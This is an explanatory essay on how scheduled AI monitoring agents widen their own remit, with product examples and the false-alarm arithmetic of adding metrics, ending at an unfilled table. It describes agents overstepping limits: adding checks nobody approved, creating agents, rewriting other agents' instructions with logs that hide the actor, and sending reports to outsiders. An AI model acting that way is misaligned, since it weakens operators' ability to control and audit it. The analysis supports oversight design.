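# When an autonomous monitoring agent should be allowed to expand its own remit

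## What a scheduled monitoring agent does and what its remit contains

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with access to tools, so it can open a web page, query a database or send an email as well as write text. A monitoring agent is an AI agent that starts on a schedule, examines chosen sources and reports what it judges worth attention. Its operator is the person or team that sets it up and is responsible for it. Its remit is everything the operator has authorised it to watch, measure, read, report and do.

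Several companies now offer such agents. PostHog's manual, *Scouts*, describes agents that search a company's product data for problems. QuantConnect's *Live Monitoring Agent* describes one that checks the news for threats to a trader's open positions, and Microsoft documents another that inspects cloud servers. OpenAI introduced its proactive agents, Dots, for Pro subscribers in September 2026. It opened them to Plus subscribers on December 2 at no extra cost, as Ortiz (2026) reported in *Dots opens up*.

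Many scheduled monitoring agents can expand their own remit. They may add a number to track, follow a new website or run more often, sometimes without anyone approving the change first.

### One run

An "always-on" agent is inactive most of the time. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide for developers, calls each active period a run. In a run, something wakes the agent, and it does its task, saves a record and goes back to sleep. The guide lists five parts around the model that make this possible: an event inbox, timers, memory, permissions and an outbox.

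A hospital's IT team might run an agent at six every morning to monitor the hospital's software suppliers. In Anthropic's design, a timer adds an event to a stored list, called the inbox, and a background program takes events off the list and starts the runs. Without the list, two events that arrive together could start two competing runs, and a crash could lose an event. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* also covers tasks that start when an email arrives or someone posts in a Slack channel, rather than at a set time.

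Next the agent loads its instructions and its memory, which consists of notes saved in earlier runs. On Anthropic's hosted service, each scheduled run opens a new session, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*. A session is the transcript of one stretch of messages and tool calls, so the agent can use what it learned yesterday only if it wrote it down. In Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, the notes are files, and a log shows which agent and session wrote each entry. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reproduces one agent's simpler checklist, a page of plain text with instructions to check email, calendar, social-media mentions and the weather two to four times a day. The agent also has a small file that records when it last checked each one.

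The agent then reads its sources and judges what it finds, whereas an ordinary alarm only fires when a number crosses a threshold. Microsoft gives the example of an error rate that has risen 15% in a day but is still too low to trigger an alarm. The agent can notice the rise and connect it with a software update from the day before. Microsoft is describing its own product, but the mechanism is simple. The model receives the number together with its history and whatever else the agent has read.

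After judging, the agent reports or stays silent. An's *When Should the Agent Speak?* surveys the research on this decision and organises it around the rule that an agent should intervene if and only if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm from interrupting. Under this rule, the agent will usually stay silent. PostHog tells its customers that most runs find nothing worth their attention, and QuantConnect's agent sends no email when it finds nothing. QuantConnect says that a quiet inbox means a clean scan, but users have to take this on trust because a crashed run would also send no email.

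Models do not always stay silent for as long as a monitoring task requires. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 monitoring tasks on ten imitation websites, among them an email service and a stock-trading page. In 20 of the tasks, the awaited event never happens, and the agent passes only if it is still watching when time runs out. GPT-5.4 passed 14 of these 20 with a plain "sleep" command. In some of the failures, it stopped early and correctly reported that the event had not occurred. With a better waiting tool, it passed 19.

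Last, the agent writes its notes. PostHog's agents record what is normal, what they have already reported and what they decided to hold back. The next run starts from those notes, so the agent's earlier judgements affect what it looks for.

### The parts of a remit

The hospital's agent exists to give the IT team early warning of trouble with the software the hospital buys. Written out, its remit is short:

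- **Categories** (the kinds of thing it tracks): security flaws, outages, end-of-support dates, contract changes.
- **Metrics** (the numbers it measures about them): 20 in all, such as critical flaws without a fix, hours of downtime this month, and days until a supplier stops supporting a version.
- **Sources** (where the information comes from): a public database of security flaws, the suppliers' security bulletins, their status pages, the hospital's contract register, and help-desk tickets about the suppliers' products.
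- **Thresholds** (when a finding is worth reporting): a fixed limit where the team has set one, such as a critical flaw left open for seven days; otherwise a value far outside the metric's usual range.
- **Schedule**: once a day, at six in the morning.
- **Recipients**: the four members of the IT team, by email.
- **Powers**: read the five sources, send the email, keep notes. It may not contact suppliers or change anything in the hospital's systems.

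Any of these lines can grow, but the growth means something different in each.

Adding a twenty-first metric to an existing category is the mildest case. If the agent starts to count medium-severity flaws as well as critical ones, it reads the same bulletins and answers a question the team has already asked. A new category adds a question. Suppose the agent begins to follow the suppliers' finances, reasonably enough, because a bankrupt supplier can't fix flaws. Someone now has to decide what counts as bad financial news. QuantConnect's agent tracks only news that could hurt a position, but its description still has to specify that fraud allegations and executive departures count, that routine earnings and mild analyst commentary do not, and that good news counts when the trader has bet against the company. If the hospital's agent creates the category on its own, it makes all of these choices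 without the team.

Adding a source changes what the agent can reach and whose words it reads. By default, a PostHog scout can reach PostHog itself, GitHub and the common software registries, and someone has to change a setting before it can read the rest of the web. In a hospital, a new source can also change the agent's legal position. OpenAI tells healthcare customers not to let event-triggered tasks handle protected health information, because its business associate agreement does not cover those tasks. US privacy law requires such an agreement before a vendor handles patient data. An agent built on these tasks could read supplier bulletins but would break OpenAI's rule if it added a source containing patients' names.

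Lowering a reporting threshold doesn't change what the agent reads, but it increases how much the agent reports. When QuantConnect's agent is unsure whether an event is serious, it reports the event and marks the severity as ambiguous. The assistant in *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026), a simulated phone for testing agents that offer help unasked, is instead told to remain silent when uncertain. Both defaults are defensible, since a trader with money at stake may prefer the extra email, while a phone owner who gets a wrong suggestion every few minutes will turn the assistant off. The right threshold depends on how much misses and false alarms harm the people who receive the reports, so an agent that changes it is guessing at its operator's priorities.

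The schedule mostly affects cost and speed. Maldaner and colleagues extended their tasks to as long as 40 minutes and compared two ways of waiting. With the sleep command, GPT-5.4 had to check the page itself after each pause, and in the shorter version of the test those pauses were often only five to ten seconds. With the second tool, a small program compared the page with an earlier copy once a second and called the model only when something had changed. The median task cost $4.65 with the sleep command and $0.48 with the second tool. The median reaction was about 16 seconds faster with the sleep command, but the model completed only 56 tasks, compared with 69 using the second tool. A 16-second difference doesn't matter for a daily report on suppliers. PostHog similarly advises users of its own product that checking more often mostly means paying to confirm that nothing has changed. Some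 designs let the agent set its own schedule within a budget. *Springdrift* (2026), an experimental system for long-lived agents, lets the agent create scheduled jobs, with default caps of 20 self-started cycles and 500,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per hour.

Adding a recipient takes almost no effort but can do real damage. The morning email is in effect a list of the hospital's unrepaired weaknesses, and four people in IT need it. If the agent decides that the suppliers would find it useful too and sends it to them, the hospital has told outsiders where it is vulnerable, even though the agent has read and measured nothing new.

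A monitoring agent may have permission to read data, report on it, or act on it. Permission to act is the largest step, because a mistake can then do more than produce a misleading email. PostHog's scouts cannot edit a customer's dashboards or alerts unless the scout's author or an administrator enables this, and the permission then covers every object of that kind in the project. One such permission covers the shared instructions that other scouts run from, so a scout that has it can change the other scouts' remits. OpenAI may pause a task for the user's review before it sends a message or changes outside data. Microsoft lets the operator choose between a review mode and an autonomous mode for each task.

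### Where the remit is written down

Software can enforce only some of these limits. A timer enforces the schedule, and permission settings can block a website, a recipient or a tool, whatever the model concludes. Categories, metrics and thresholds are usually written in prose, which the model interprets afresh on every run. One of Microsoft's sample instructions leaves little to interpret, since it asks the agent to report any application with a restart in the last 24 hours, memory use above 80% or an error rate above 1%. The checklist in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* is much looser. It includes "Something interesting you found" among the reasons for contacting the user, and the agent can interpret that phrase very broadly without anyone changing the text.

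The written description of an agent can also conflict with its settings. QuantConnect promises that its agent will never recommend a trade or a change to the portfolio, but its published list of the agent's tools includes create_live_algorithm, which, judging by the name, starts a trading program. There may be a harmless reason, but an operator who wants to know an agent's remit has to read both the instructions and the list of tools. Where the tools allow more than the instructions do, only the model's interpretation of its instructions keeps the agent within its remit.

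### Expansion, and better ways of doing the same job

An expansion is any change that widens the remit, whether someone writes it into a setting or the agent just starts reading its instructions more broadly. The practical test is to compare the written list with what the agent now does. If the list still describes it, the agent has found a better method. With the second waiting tool in *SentinelBench*, for example, the agent watches the same page for the same event at a tenth of the cost. The hospital's agent would also be improving its method if it learned to recognise when reports in two places describe the same outage, or read a bulletin's summary table before its full text.

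PostHog makes a similar distinction for people who steer its scouts. A temporary hint, such as a request to look harder at one part of the product this week, goes into a note, while a permanent change of threshold or scope requires an edit to the scout itself. If a customer's own scout finds that its instructions name a database table that does not exist, or set a threshold that it keeps having to correct, it can propose new wording with evidence, but a person decides whether to apply it.

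Some changes are hard to classify as repairs or expansions. Suppose a supplier closes its status page and moves the same information to an outside hosting company, and the agent follows the link there. If the remit lists "the suppliers' status pages", this is a repair, much like correcting a table name. But the new address belongs to a different company, and if someone has to loosen a permission before the agent can reach it, the agent's access has widened even though it is monitoring the same information. It is sensible to treat the change as a repair when the old page points to the new one and the existing permissions allow access, and as an expansion otherwise.

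Or suppose a bulletin traces a flaw to a free software component that six of the suppliers build into their products. The agent's job includes looking up the component in the flaw database to judge how serious the problem is. But the agent then starts checking the component every morning, and after a month it is tracking a dozen like it. This ongoing monitoring expands the remit because the agent is watching more things and producing a longer report, even though the category arguably hasn't changed, since each component bears on security flaws in the suppliers' software.

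A useful policy has to specify, for each line of that list, which changes the agent may make alone and on what conditions, because the two simpler policies work badly for the hospital. If the agent may change nothing alone, four busy people must confirm every moved web address. Allowing any change that serves its purpose would let it use "trouble with the software the hospital buys" to justify monitoring the suppliers' finances, their employees' social-media posts and eventually the hospital's own staff, since they use the software.

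## How new categories, metrics and sources enter the remit

An agent can expand its remit by editing its own checklist, saving notes that steer later runs, creating new schedules or new agents, or editing instructions that other agents share. It can also start reading its existing instructions more broadly, which leaves no written record. Its reach can also grow without the agent doing anything, when a colleague connects new data or the vendor ships an update. When an operator decides which changes an agent may make alone, it matters where each change is made, how soon it takes effect and who is likely to see it.

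### Editing its own checklist

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that runs on its user's machine and communicates with the user through chat apps. In July 2026, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, the agent woke every 30 minutes by default and read a text file called HEARTBEAT.md. The sample file included a quick scan of the inboxes for anything urgent and a light daytime check-in with the user. The default prompt instructed the agent to follow the file strictly and not to infer old tasks from earlier chats.

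The agent could rewrite HEARTBEAT.md when the user asked it to in a chat. The user could also give permission in advance by adding one line to the prompt: "If the checklist becomes stale, update HEARTBEAT.md with a better one." That line didn't define "stale" or "better", so the agent had to judge both. The new text took effect at the next heartbeat. Because the prompt still told the agent to follow the file strictly, the agent's additions carried the same authority as the user's original instructions. The agent could also add timed tasks, because the file could list checks with their own intervals.

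If the hospital's agent had worked this way, it could have added "check the suppliers' financial news every two hours" to HEARTBEAT.md one morning and been following that instruction by lunchtime. The IT team might not have noticed. Anyone with access to the agent's workspace could read the file, but they had to open it. By default, the runs sent no message to outside chat apps, and the chat history hid replies reporting that nothing needed attention. OpenClaw's documentation described no version history for the file and no notification when it changed.

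According to OpenClaw's release notes for *v2026.8.1*, the software no longer reads HEARTBEAT.md when it runs, and users have to run a repair command to move existing checklists into a database. The notes list reliability gains, such as queued wake-ups that survive a busy period, and don't mention agents that rewrote their own checklists. Whatever the motive, the new design restricts agents from expanding their remit in this way.

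OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* explains that by November each recurring check was a separate job with its own schedule, prompt, model and delivery settings. A job can also have a "scratch", a short private note that the model receives at each run. During a run the agent can read and rewrite its own job's scratch but gains no access to other jobs. The software no longer treats a list of tasks in the scratch as a schedule, so the agent can't start a new timed check by rewriting it.

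Writes to the scratch also go through a revision check. The database numbers each version of the note, and a writer can specify which version it expects to replace. If someone has saved a newer version, the write fails. This stops an agent from overwriting an operator's edit that it hasn't seen, but it doesn't test whether the new text widens the agent's remit.

OpenClaw's more recent documentation adds two limits. According to *Manage automations*, only the installation's owner, an operator or a job's own runs can write to that job's scratch. According to *Automation payloads*, a job created by an agent gets at most the tools available in the conversation turn that created it, and the agent cannot add to that list later.

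The agent can still decide to watch more. OpenClaw's sample scratch begins with an instruction about what to look for, "Check for newly blocked work", and the job's own run may replace it with a longer one without anyone's approval. So the redesign mostly limits how much one edit can change. In July an edit could change everything the agent checked and how often, whereas now it changes one job.

The agent has a much wider remit in a conversation with its owner than in its unattended 6 a.m. run. By default, anyone with administrator rights who is talking to the agent can have it inspect, update, run or remove any existing job on the installation, whoever created it. Each operation uses a one-time grant that expires after 60 seconds, and a setting can remove this wider power.

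### Notes that steer later runs

An agent that can't change its instructions can often still write to its memory. PostHog's scouts can always do this without the project administrator's permission. A note about what is normal for a product also sets a threshold, because the next run will treat anything within the normal range as not worth reporting.

Memory can also make a temporary instruction permanent. PostHog lets people leave a scout a note with an expiry date, such as a request to watch one sign-up page closely this week. When someone dismisses a report and types a reason, PostHog also forwards that reason to later runs for 30 days. But each run copies anything it considers durable from these notes into its own memory, and PostHog gives no expiry date for that memory. If the scout decides that the sign-up page request reflects a lasting interest, it may still be watching the page closely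 months later, when the person who set the expiry date would reasonably believe it had stopped.

Sometimes the notes come from outside the monitoring job. Nous Research's Hermes Agent starts each scheduled job with no record of earlier conversations, but it does load two persistent files, MEMORY.md and USER.md, according to the company's *Cron Internals*. A preference the user mentioned while planning a holiday can therefore affect a monitoring job the next morning.

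In May 2026 Anthropic released a research preview of "dreaming", a scheduled process that edits memory between runs. It reads the transcripts of past sessions and the stored notes, looks for patterns, and reorganises the notes so that agents do better next time. Developers choose whether the changes go in automatically or wait for review. The announcement doesn't give the default or describe what a reviewer sees.

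Dreaming can find things that no single agent could, such as a mistake that several agents keep making. It also looks for "workflows that agents converge on", which in a monitoring system could turn a habit into a rule. Suppose three of the hospital's agents have each started to look up a supplier's finances after an outage, though none of them recorded this as part of its job. Dreaming may then record it as the usual way to investigate an outage, and every agent that reads the note will do it. The best result Anthropic reports is that the legal-software company Harvey saw completion rates rise about sixfold in its own tests. Harvey's agents draft long documents, and their completion rate doesn't measure whether monitoring agents stay within their remits.

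OpenClaw's agents can write skills for themselves after difficult work. A skill is a file of reusable instructions for a kind of task, and is more structured than a note. Over 2026 the developers gave agents more freedom to write skills, the opposite of what they did with checklists. In May the feature was experimental and off by default, and OpenClaw's *Skill workshop plugin* advised users to look at pending changes before allowing automatic ones. In June OpenClaw still argued that the user should see the draft first, because you can ignore one bad answer but a bad skill repeats its mistake in later work. By September agents wrote skills automatically by default, without an additional prompt for approval.

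In the November version, every change applies immediately. The software saves the previous version first so that the user can restore it, according to OpenClaw's *Skill Workshop*. A background review starts after ten model steps in a conversation and makes at most one change. A monitoring job doesn't trigger this review because scheduled runs don't count towards the ten steps, according to OpenClaw's *Self-learning*. But the agent's future sessions load the skills it learned in ordinary chats, even if those skills aren't on the operator's lists of permitted skills. A correction made in a chat about how to investigate one outage could therefore change the morning check.

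The June argument for showing the draft first still seems right to me for monitoring, because an undo option is an adequate substitute only if somebody notices the change. OpenClaw's control panel displays a notice with an undo button, but notices in chat apps are off by default, so someone who uses the agent only through a chat app gets none. Users who want to see drafts first can switch to a "propose" mode, which holds up to 50 drafts for review.

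### New schedules and new agents

A new schedule can expand the remit more than a new line in a checklist, because it creates a new series of runs. Amp, a coding agent, lets its agents set their own schedules and resume at the set time with their saved prompt and full history. *Right on Schedule*, Amp's short announcement of the feature, suggests asking an agent to inspect errors every hour, group the related ones, and start a new thread to fix each new group. The number of threads then depends on how many new groups appear, so a night with many different errors can produce dozens of threads without anyone changing an instruction. The announcement doesn't cover whether a person must approve a schedule, how many an agent may create, or where the user can see them all.

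According to Nous Research, its Hermes agent can use a tool to create, edit, pause and remove scheduled jobs during a chat, but the software switches that tool off during a scheduled job. The developers call this a "recursion guard". It prevents a monitoring run from using the tool to create a second monitoring job, which could create a third. The guard has little downside, because an agent that finds a good reason for another check can suggest it in its report.

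When a user has asked an OpenClaw agent for substantially the same thing several times, the agent offers to make it a recurring job and restates the task and timing in plain words. If the user agrees, the agent creates the job, runs it immediately so that the user sees real output, and deletes it if the test fails. The job starts out enabled. OpenClaw's *How automations work* explains that nothing supervises a disabled job, so one waiting for a confirmation that never comes would go unnoticed.

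This sequence is sensible, but the request for confirmation is guidance in the model's prompt. If the model doesn't ask, only the operator's separate tool policies and approvals can stop it from creating the job. The confirmation step is therefore weaker than Hermes's guard, which works whatever the model concludes.

An earlier OpenClaw feature inferred follow-ups that nobody had requested. As OpenClaw described it in June 2026, a hidden pass could read the recent exchange after each reply and look for a reason to check in later, such as the user mentioning an interview the next day. The feature was off by default and delivered at most three follow-ups a day unless the user changed the limit. When a follow-up came due, the agent ran without tools, so it could only send a message or drop the matter. The user could list and dismiss the stored follow-ups. With these limits, a wrong inference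 would result in one unwanted message.

Agents may also change how often an existing job runs. Since version 2026.8.1, an OpenClaw job can propose the time of its next check, and the scheduler forces the proposal into bounds the operator has set. This is a simple example of a pre-authorised range, a set of changes that a person has approved in advance. It works well for timing because the software can compare two numbers, but bounds for a new category would be much harder to write down.

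At PostHog, creating a new agent, which the company calls a scout, can be as simple as creating a file. A scout is "at its core" a skill, according to PostHog's *What is a Scout?*, and its instructions are a few hundred lines of English. According to Tessl's registry copy of *authoring-scouts*, PostHog's guide for people who write scouts, if a skill's name begins with "signals-scout-" and it has no settings yet, PostHog's software gives it default settings, switches it on and runs it every 24 hours. Registration takes up to about half an hour.

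PostHog's optional write access to skills lets a scout create them. This implies that a scout could start another scout by saving a file under the right name. PostHog doesn't present this as a use of the permission, and its documentation doesn't mention a check that would prevent it. An administrator who grants the permission should assume that it lets scouts create new agents.

### Instructions that other agents share

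A scout with write access to skills can also change scouts that already exist. At the start of a run, PostHog's software loads the text of each scout's skill word for word as that scout's main instructions. If one scout edits another's skill, the second scout follows the new text from its next run, even if nobody has changed its settings. A scout with write access can edit its own instructions too, whereas a scout without it can only propose an edit for a person to apply.

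In the guide, PostHog tells authors to think twice before granting this permission. It recommends that the scout's instructions name the skills it looks after and put other scouts off limits unless maintaining them is its job. This is good advice, but the permission itself covers every skill in the project, so the limit exists only in written instructions that the model has to interpret. There are still good reasons to grant the access. PostHog's catalogue of designs includes a scout that reviews the other scouts, and a company with thirty scouts might well want one that can update references to a renamed database table in all of them at once.

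It can be hard to tell afterwards which scout made an edit. PostHog's activity log records the change under the name of the person the scout acts for. It marks the change as coming through an automated connection, but doesn't name the scout or the run. When one scout edits another, the second scout's owner sees its behaviour change and finds a colleague's name in the log.

Shared memory can have a similar effect less formally. Anthropic's dreaming carries lessons from one agent's sessions to other agents and so influences what they do, even though their written instructions stay the same. OpenClaw avoids this by limiting each learned skill to a single agent.

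### A broader reading of the same words

An expansion of the remit is hardest to find when nobody writes it down. The instruction "Quick scan: anything urgent in inboxes?" can cover one mailbox or four, and "urgent" can grow from a deadline today to a deadline this month. The agent interprets the instruction anew at each run, so a broader reading takes effect immediately and may disappear the next day. The only evidence is in the reports and transcripts, and someone has to compare them with the instruction to detect the change.

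A missing instruction gives the agent even more discretion. In OpenClaw's July design, if HEARTBEAT.md was empty, the software skipped the run and saved the cost. If the file was missing, the run went ahead and the model decided what to do. Deleting the checklist gave the agent more freedom than clearing it, which is probably the opposite of what a user who deleted it intended. The current design keeps this distinction. The standard check OpenClaw sets up for new users skips a run if its scratch is explicitly empty, but runs if there is no scratch.

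The July documentation was also inconsistent about how broad the standing instruction was. It described the default prompt as "intentionally broad" and attributed two phrases to it, one about considering outstanding tasks and one about checking up on the user. Neither phrase appears in the default prompt printed higher up, which instructs the agent to follow the file and not to infer old tasks. Readers can only settle how broad the instruction is by reading the exact prompt, because the description alone would lead them to expect an agent that looks for things to do instead of keeping to its list.

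A broad reading of the remit is more likely to last once the agent records it. When the hospital's agent looks up a software component for one bulletin, it may note that it has started following the component. The next run then treats the component as something the agent watches, so a lookup that was a matter of interpretation and might never have recurred becomes a standing check. This makes it hard to control memory separately from instructions. Even if an operator forbids the agent to edit its checklist, the agent could still add checks through its memory.

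### Reach that arrives from outside

An agent's access can widen without the agent doing anything unusual. PostHog scouts can read anything in the PostHog project, including sources that people add later. A company can add a Slack channel, its billing system or a support inbox without connecting it to each scout separately. PostHog advertises this as a strength in *Scout examples*, which tells customers that a scout can watch almost anything they bring into PostHog.

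Suppose the hospital ran its supplier check as a scout, and a colleague in another department added the patients' support inbox to the same project to make a chart. The scout could then read patients' messages, though its instructions, schedule and settings would look the same as before. The colleague would know about the new data and the IT team would know about the scout, but neither would have a particular reason to think about both.

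Some of PostHog's other connections are narrower, because an operator chooses which code repositories a scout can read, whether it can reach the whole web, and which of the team's shared connections to outside services it may use. However, the authoring guide says that in projects where PostHog has not yet activated enforcement, a run may also load the personal connections of the person it acts for. That person could connect a private account for their own use and unknowingly give the scout access to it.

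Anthropic's routines, which are saved tasks for its coding agent Claude Code, get their access to outside services when the user creates them. According to Anthropic's *Automate work with routines*, as of April 2026, a new routine includes every outside service the user has connected, unless the user removes some. Routines run without approval prompts. A person who connected their email, calendar and file storage months ago for other purposes may give all three to a routine that only needs to read code. Anthropic describes this default for newly created routines and doesn't state that services connected later are added automatically.

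Routines can still change afterwards through the code they read. Each run makes a fresh copy of the repository, and the agent can use any skills saved there. A teammate who adds a skill can therefore influence the next run, even though the routine belongs to someone else's account.

OpenClaw has gone furthest in fixing a job's access at the start. A job created by an agent can use only the tools on its list. For certain connected apps, the software also checks that list against current policy at every run, so access can shrink but not grow unless someone reauthorises the job. Jobs created by an operator have looser limits by default. If the operator doesn't list any tools, the job gets an unrestricted policy, which would presumably cover tools installed later.

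Finally, the vendor can change the agent. PostHog automatically updates the instructions of its built-in scouts for every enrolled project. A customer can stop these updates by editing a scout, but then also misses later improvements. A scout also uses PostHog's default model unless the customer has early access to a setting that locks the model. If PostHog changes the default, the new model may interpret "unusual" or "serious" differently in the same instructions.

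Between May and September 2026, OpenClaw changed its default for learned skills from no automatic learning to automatic learning without an approval prompt. Someone who chose the software in spring because it asked first would have needed to follow its documentation to know that new installations no longer did. PostHog has also added to the list of powers a scout can hold, which by December 2026 included changing customer-support tickets. These additions are much easier to accept because PostHog keeps each power off until a person grants it.

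These products change from month to month, so the table gives the date of each product's documentation. A dash means the documentation doesn't cover the route.

| Product and date | Own checklist or settings | Memory | New schedules or agents | Shared instructions | Broader reading | Reach from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, July 2026 | Yes, on request or with one line in the prompt | – | Timed tasks inside the checklist | – | If the file is missing, the model decides what to do | – |
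| OpenClaw, August to December 2026 | Own job's notes, with revision checks; any job when an administrator asks | Learned skills apply at once by default, with undo | Agent offers, user confirms; the prompt contains the rule | Each learned skill belongs to one agent | The standard check runs even if its notes are missing | Fixed tool ceiling for agent-created jobs; no ceiling for operators' jobs unless they set one |
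| PostHog scouts, November and December 2026 | Only with write access to skills; otherwise the scout proposes | Always writable | Apparently possible with write access to skills | Yes, with write access to skills | – | Any data added to the project; automatic updates to built-in scouts |
| Anthropic, managed agents, May 2026 | – | Dreaming updates notes automatically or after review | A lead agent can delegate to specialists | Dreaming carries lessons between agents | – | – |
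| Anthropic, routines, April 2026 | – | – | User creates routines in a form or a chat | Skills in the shared repository | – | All connected services included at creation unless removed |
| Amp, undated | – | Keeps full history between wake-ups | Yes; approval and limits not stated | – | – | – |
| Nous Research, Hermes Agent, November 2026 | – | Persistent files load in every scheduled run | In chats only; off during scheduled runs | – | – | – |

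## What a wider remit gains and what each added metric costs

An agent that can't expand its own remit watches only what somebody thought of when they set it up. That list goes out of date as the world changes, which is the main argument for letting the agent add to it. The main argument against is that every added metric produces some false alarms, and people who receive too many stop reading the alerts.

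### A fixed list in a changing world

Google launched Flu Trends in 2008 to estimate flu levels in the United States from people's searches. Official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) arrived one to two weeks late, while search data were ready in about a day. Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues chose the searches by scoring 50 million common queries on how closely each one's weekly volume followed the CDC's figures (*Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, 2009). They then added the best scorers to a model until its predictions stopped improving, which left 45 queries. On data the team had held back, the model's estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

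A new strain of H1N1 flu appeared a few months later, in spring 2009, and the model underestimated it. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States during the 2009 Influenza Virus A (H1N1) Pandemic* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) found that people searched differently during this outbreak, which came outside the normal flu season. By then, Google had replaced the model with one that used about 160 queries.

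*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) reported that the longer list led Flu Trends to err in the other direction instead. It overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, and at one point in early 2013 its estimate was more than double the CDC's. The paper partly blamed the number of candidate queries. With 50 million queries and only 1,152 data points, some will match the flu figures by luck or because they also peak in winter. (In the original work, "oscar nominations" ranked 81st.) The paper also blamed Google's continual changes to its search engine. For example, Google had started to suggest further searches and to show possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms, which could increase flu-related searches without any increase in flu.

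Google Flu Trends is better evidence for updating a list of metrics than for lengthening it. Lazer and colleagues found that three-week-old CDC data predicted current flu better than Flu Trends, and that combining the two and recalibrating regularly was better than using either alone. A monitoring agent needs a similar check. If it can add metrics but never learns which of its warnings were right, it can easily add some that correlate with the problem only by coincidence, as searches for "oscar nominations" did with flu.

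### Categories nobody listed

Some systems find their categories in the data, so nobody has to supply a list of topics. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) describes a tool that does this for conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. A model extracts attributes such as topic and language from each conversation. The tool then groups similar conversations, a model writes a title and summary for each group, and the tool arranges the groups in a hierarchy that analysts can browse. In a million conversations, the tool found large, predictable groups, such as web and mobile app development (over 10% of the total), and thousands of small ones, including dream interpretation and crossword hints.

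The unplanned categories helped with safety too. In September 2024 Clio exposed a network of automated accounts that were producing spam to influence search engines. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so a system that checked conversations one at a time would have missed the network. Clio also found harmful requests that the existing classifiers had missed because the user had asked for a translation, and harmless conversations that they had wrongly flagged, including some about combat statistics in Dungeons & Dragons. Clio and the classifiers mostly agreed on which groups of conversations were worrying, with a correlation of 0.71. Anthropic selected these examples from its own system, and it doesn't report how many of the new categories were useless.

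Anthropic staff reviewed the groups Clio found and decided which accounts to examine, so a new category did not trigger enforcement automatically. Clio is therefore good evidence for letting software propose categories, but it provides little evidence on whether software should act on them.

*Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025) later used the tool to sort conversations into an existing list of occupational tasks. This gives up open-ended discovery, but it lets researchers compare the results with job statistics. Anthropic's *enabling independent research* reports that three outside institutions ran their own studies through the tool in spring 2026. Stanford and Oxford each studied about 250,000 chatbot conversations, and the AI evaluator METR studied about 250,000 coding sessions. Anthropic reviewed every group by hand before sharing the results. In August 2026 it renamed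 the tool Anthropic Insights.

A system has to read a lot of material nobody flagged to find a category nobody listed. Clio protects the people in that material by removing personal details, hiding small groups and using a model to check the summaries. *Urania* (2025) points out that these protections are heuristic and offers a version with differential privacy, a formal guarantee that limits how much any one person's data can affect the published result. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio loaded with synthetic medical chats. Knowing only a person's age, gender and one symptom, they extracted the medical history from up to 65% of the chats. Outside testers Anthropic brought in for a privacy audit had failed to identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that the audit assumed too weak an attacker.

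### Choosing what to look at

NASA's Curiosity rover has chosen some of its own targets on Mars since May 2016. Its ChemCam instrument fires a laser at a rock and analyses the light to find out what the rock contains. Signals between Earth and Mars are slow and infrequent, so waiting for scientists to pick a rock after each drive wastes time. The AEGIS software finds rocks in the rover's camera images, ranks them by criteria the scientists have set, and aims the instrument at the best match. Francis, Estlin and colleagues (2017) reported in *AEGIS autonomous targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory* that, across 2.5 kilometres of new terrain, the software hit the most desired material more than 93% of the time, compared with the roughly 24% they expected without intelligent targeting.

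In July 2025 NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory tested "dynamic targeting" on CogniSAT-6, a commercial satellite. The satellite tilted to look about 500 kilometres ahead, checked the image for cloud, and decided whether to photograph the ground when it got there. This took 60 to 90 seconds, too little time to ask anyone. NASA planned later tests in which the satellite would search for storms, wildfires or volcanic eruptions.

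Neither system expands its remit, because people wrote the criteria and the written description still covers what the system does. AEGIS, for example, can't add clouds to its targets. But both show that software can choose individual targets well when people have specified what makes a good one. The benefit was large because the observation would otherwise have been lost. The hospital's agent gains much less from deciding alone, because it reports to a team that will be at work in two hours.

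Real outages can be closer to the rover's situation. Mukkolakkal (2026), in *Deploy, Calibrate, Monitor, Heal — No Human Required*, describes an agent that maintains Elasticsearch, a search database. After the database had been down for 18 hours, the agent looked beyond it to the machines it ran on and found that another application had left about 350 gigabytes of old data on their disks. Mukkolakkal argues that no preset rules would have covered this. That is a fair claim about the cause, but a plain disk-space alarm would have caught the symptom, since one of the disks was 85% full. The evidence is a single incident, reported by the system's developer.

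The agent could investigate only because Mukkolakkal had already given it administrator access to the host machines, which is a lot of power to grant in case of unforeseen problems. It also used about 360,000 tokens per investigation, or roughly 100 million a day at its normal five-minute interval.

All of these gains depend on the agent choosing metrics well, and an agent that is good at testing ideas isn't necessarily good at picking them. *AutoAlphaBench* (2026) measures how well agents find signals that predict investment returns, either by testing hypotheses they are given or by choosing their own with the same testing budget. Claude Opus 5.5 came first when it was given hypotheses and last when it chose its own. When agents could consult earlier proposals, their discoveries were more varied, but average quality on later data fell. Lasting patterns are unusually hard to find in financial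 markets, so they may be easier to find in a hospital's supplier data. Still, an operator shouldn't assume that an agent which investigates alerts well will also choose good metrics.

### How false alarms add up

Suppose an agent checks k metrics once a day, and each has a probability a of raising a false alarm when nothing is wrong. The chance that one metric stays quiet is 1 − a. If the metrics are independent, the chance that all of them stay quiet is (1 − a)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

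1 − (1 − a)ᵏ.

With the hospital's 20 metrics and a = 1%, the agent raises a false alarm on 18% of days, or a bit more than once a week. With 200 metrics, it does so on 87% of days.

The operator can bring the figure back down by making each metric's threshold stricter, but the agent then misses more real problems. The table shows how many, assuming that each metric follows a normal distribution, that only high values matter, and that a real problem raises the metric by three standard deviations (a measure of the metric's usual day-to-day variation).

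| Metrics | Days with a false alarm, at a = 1% | False alarms a year, at a = 1% | Value of a that keeps the figure at 18% of days | Chance of catching a real problem at that stricter value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
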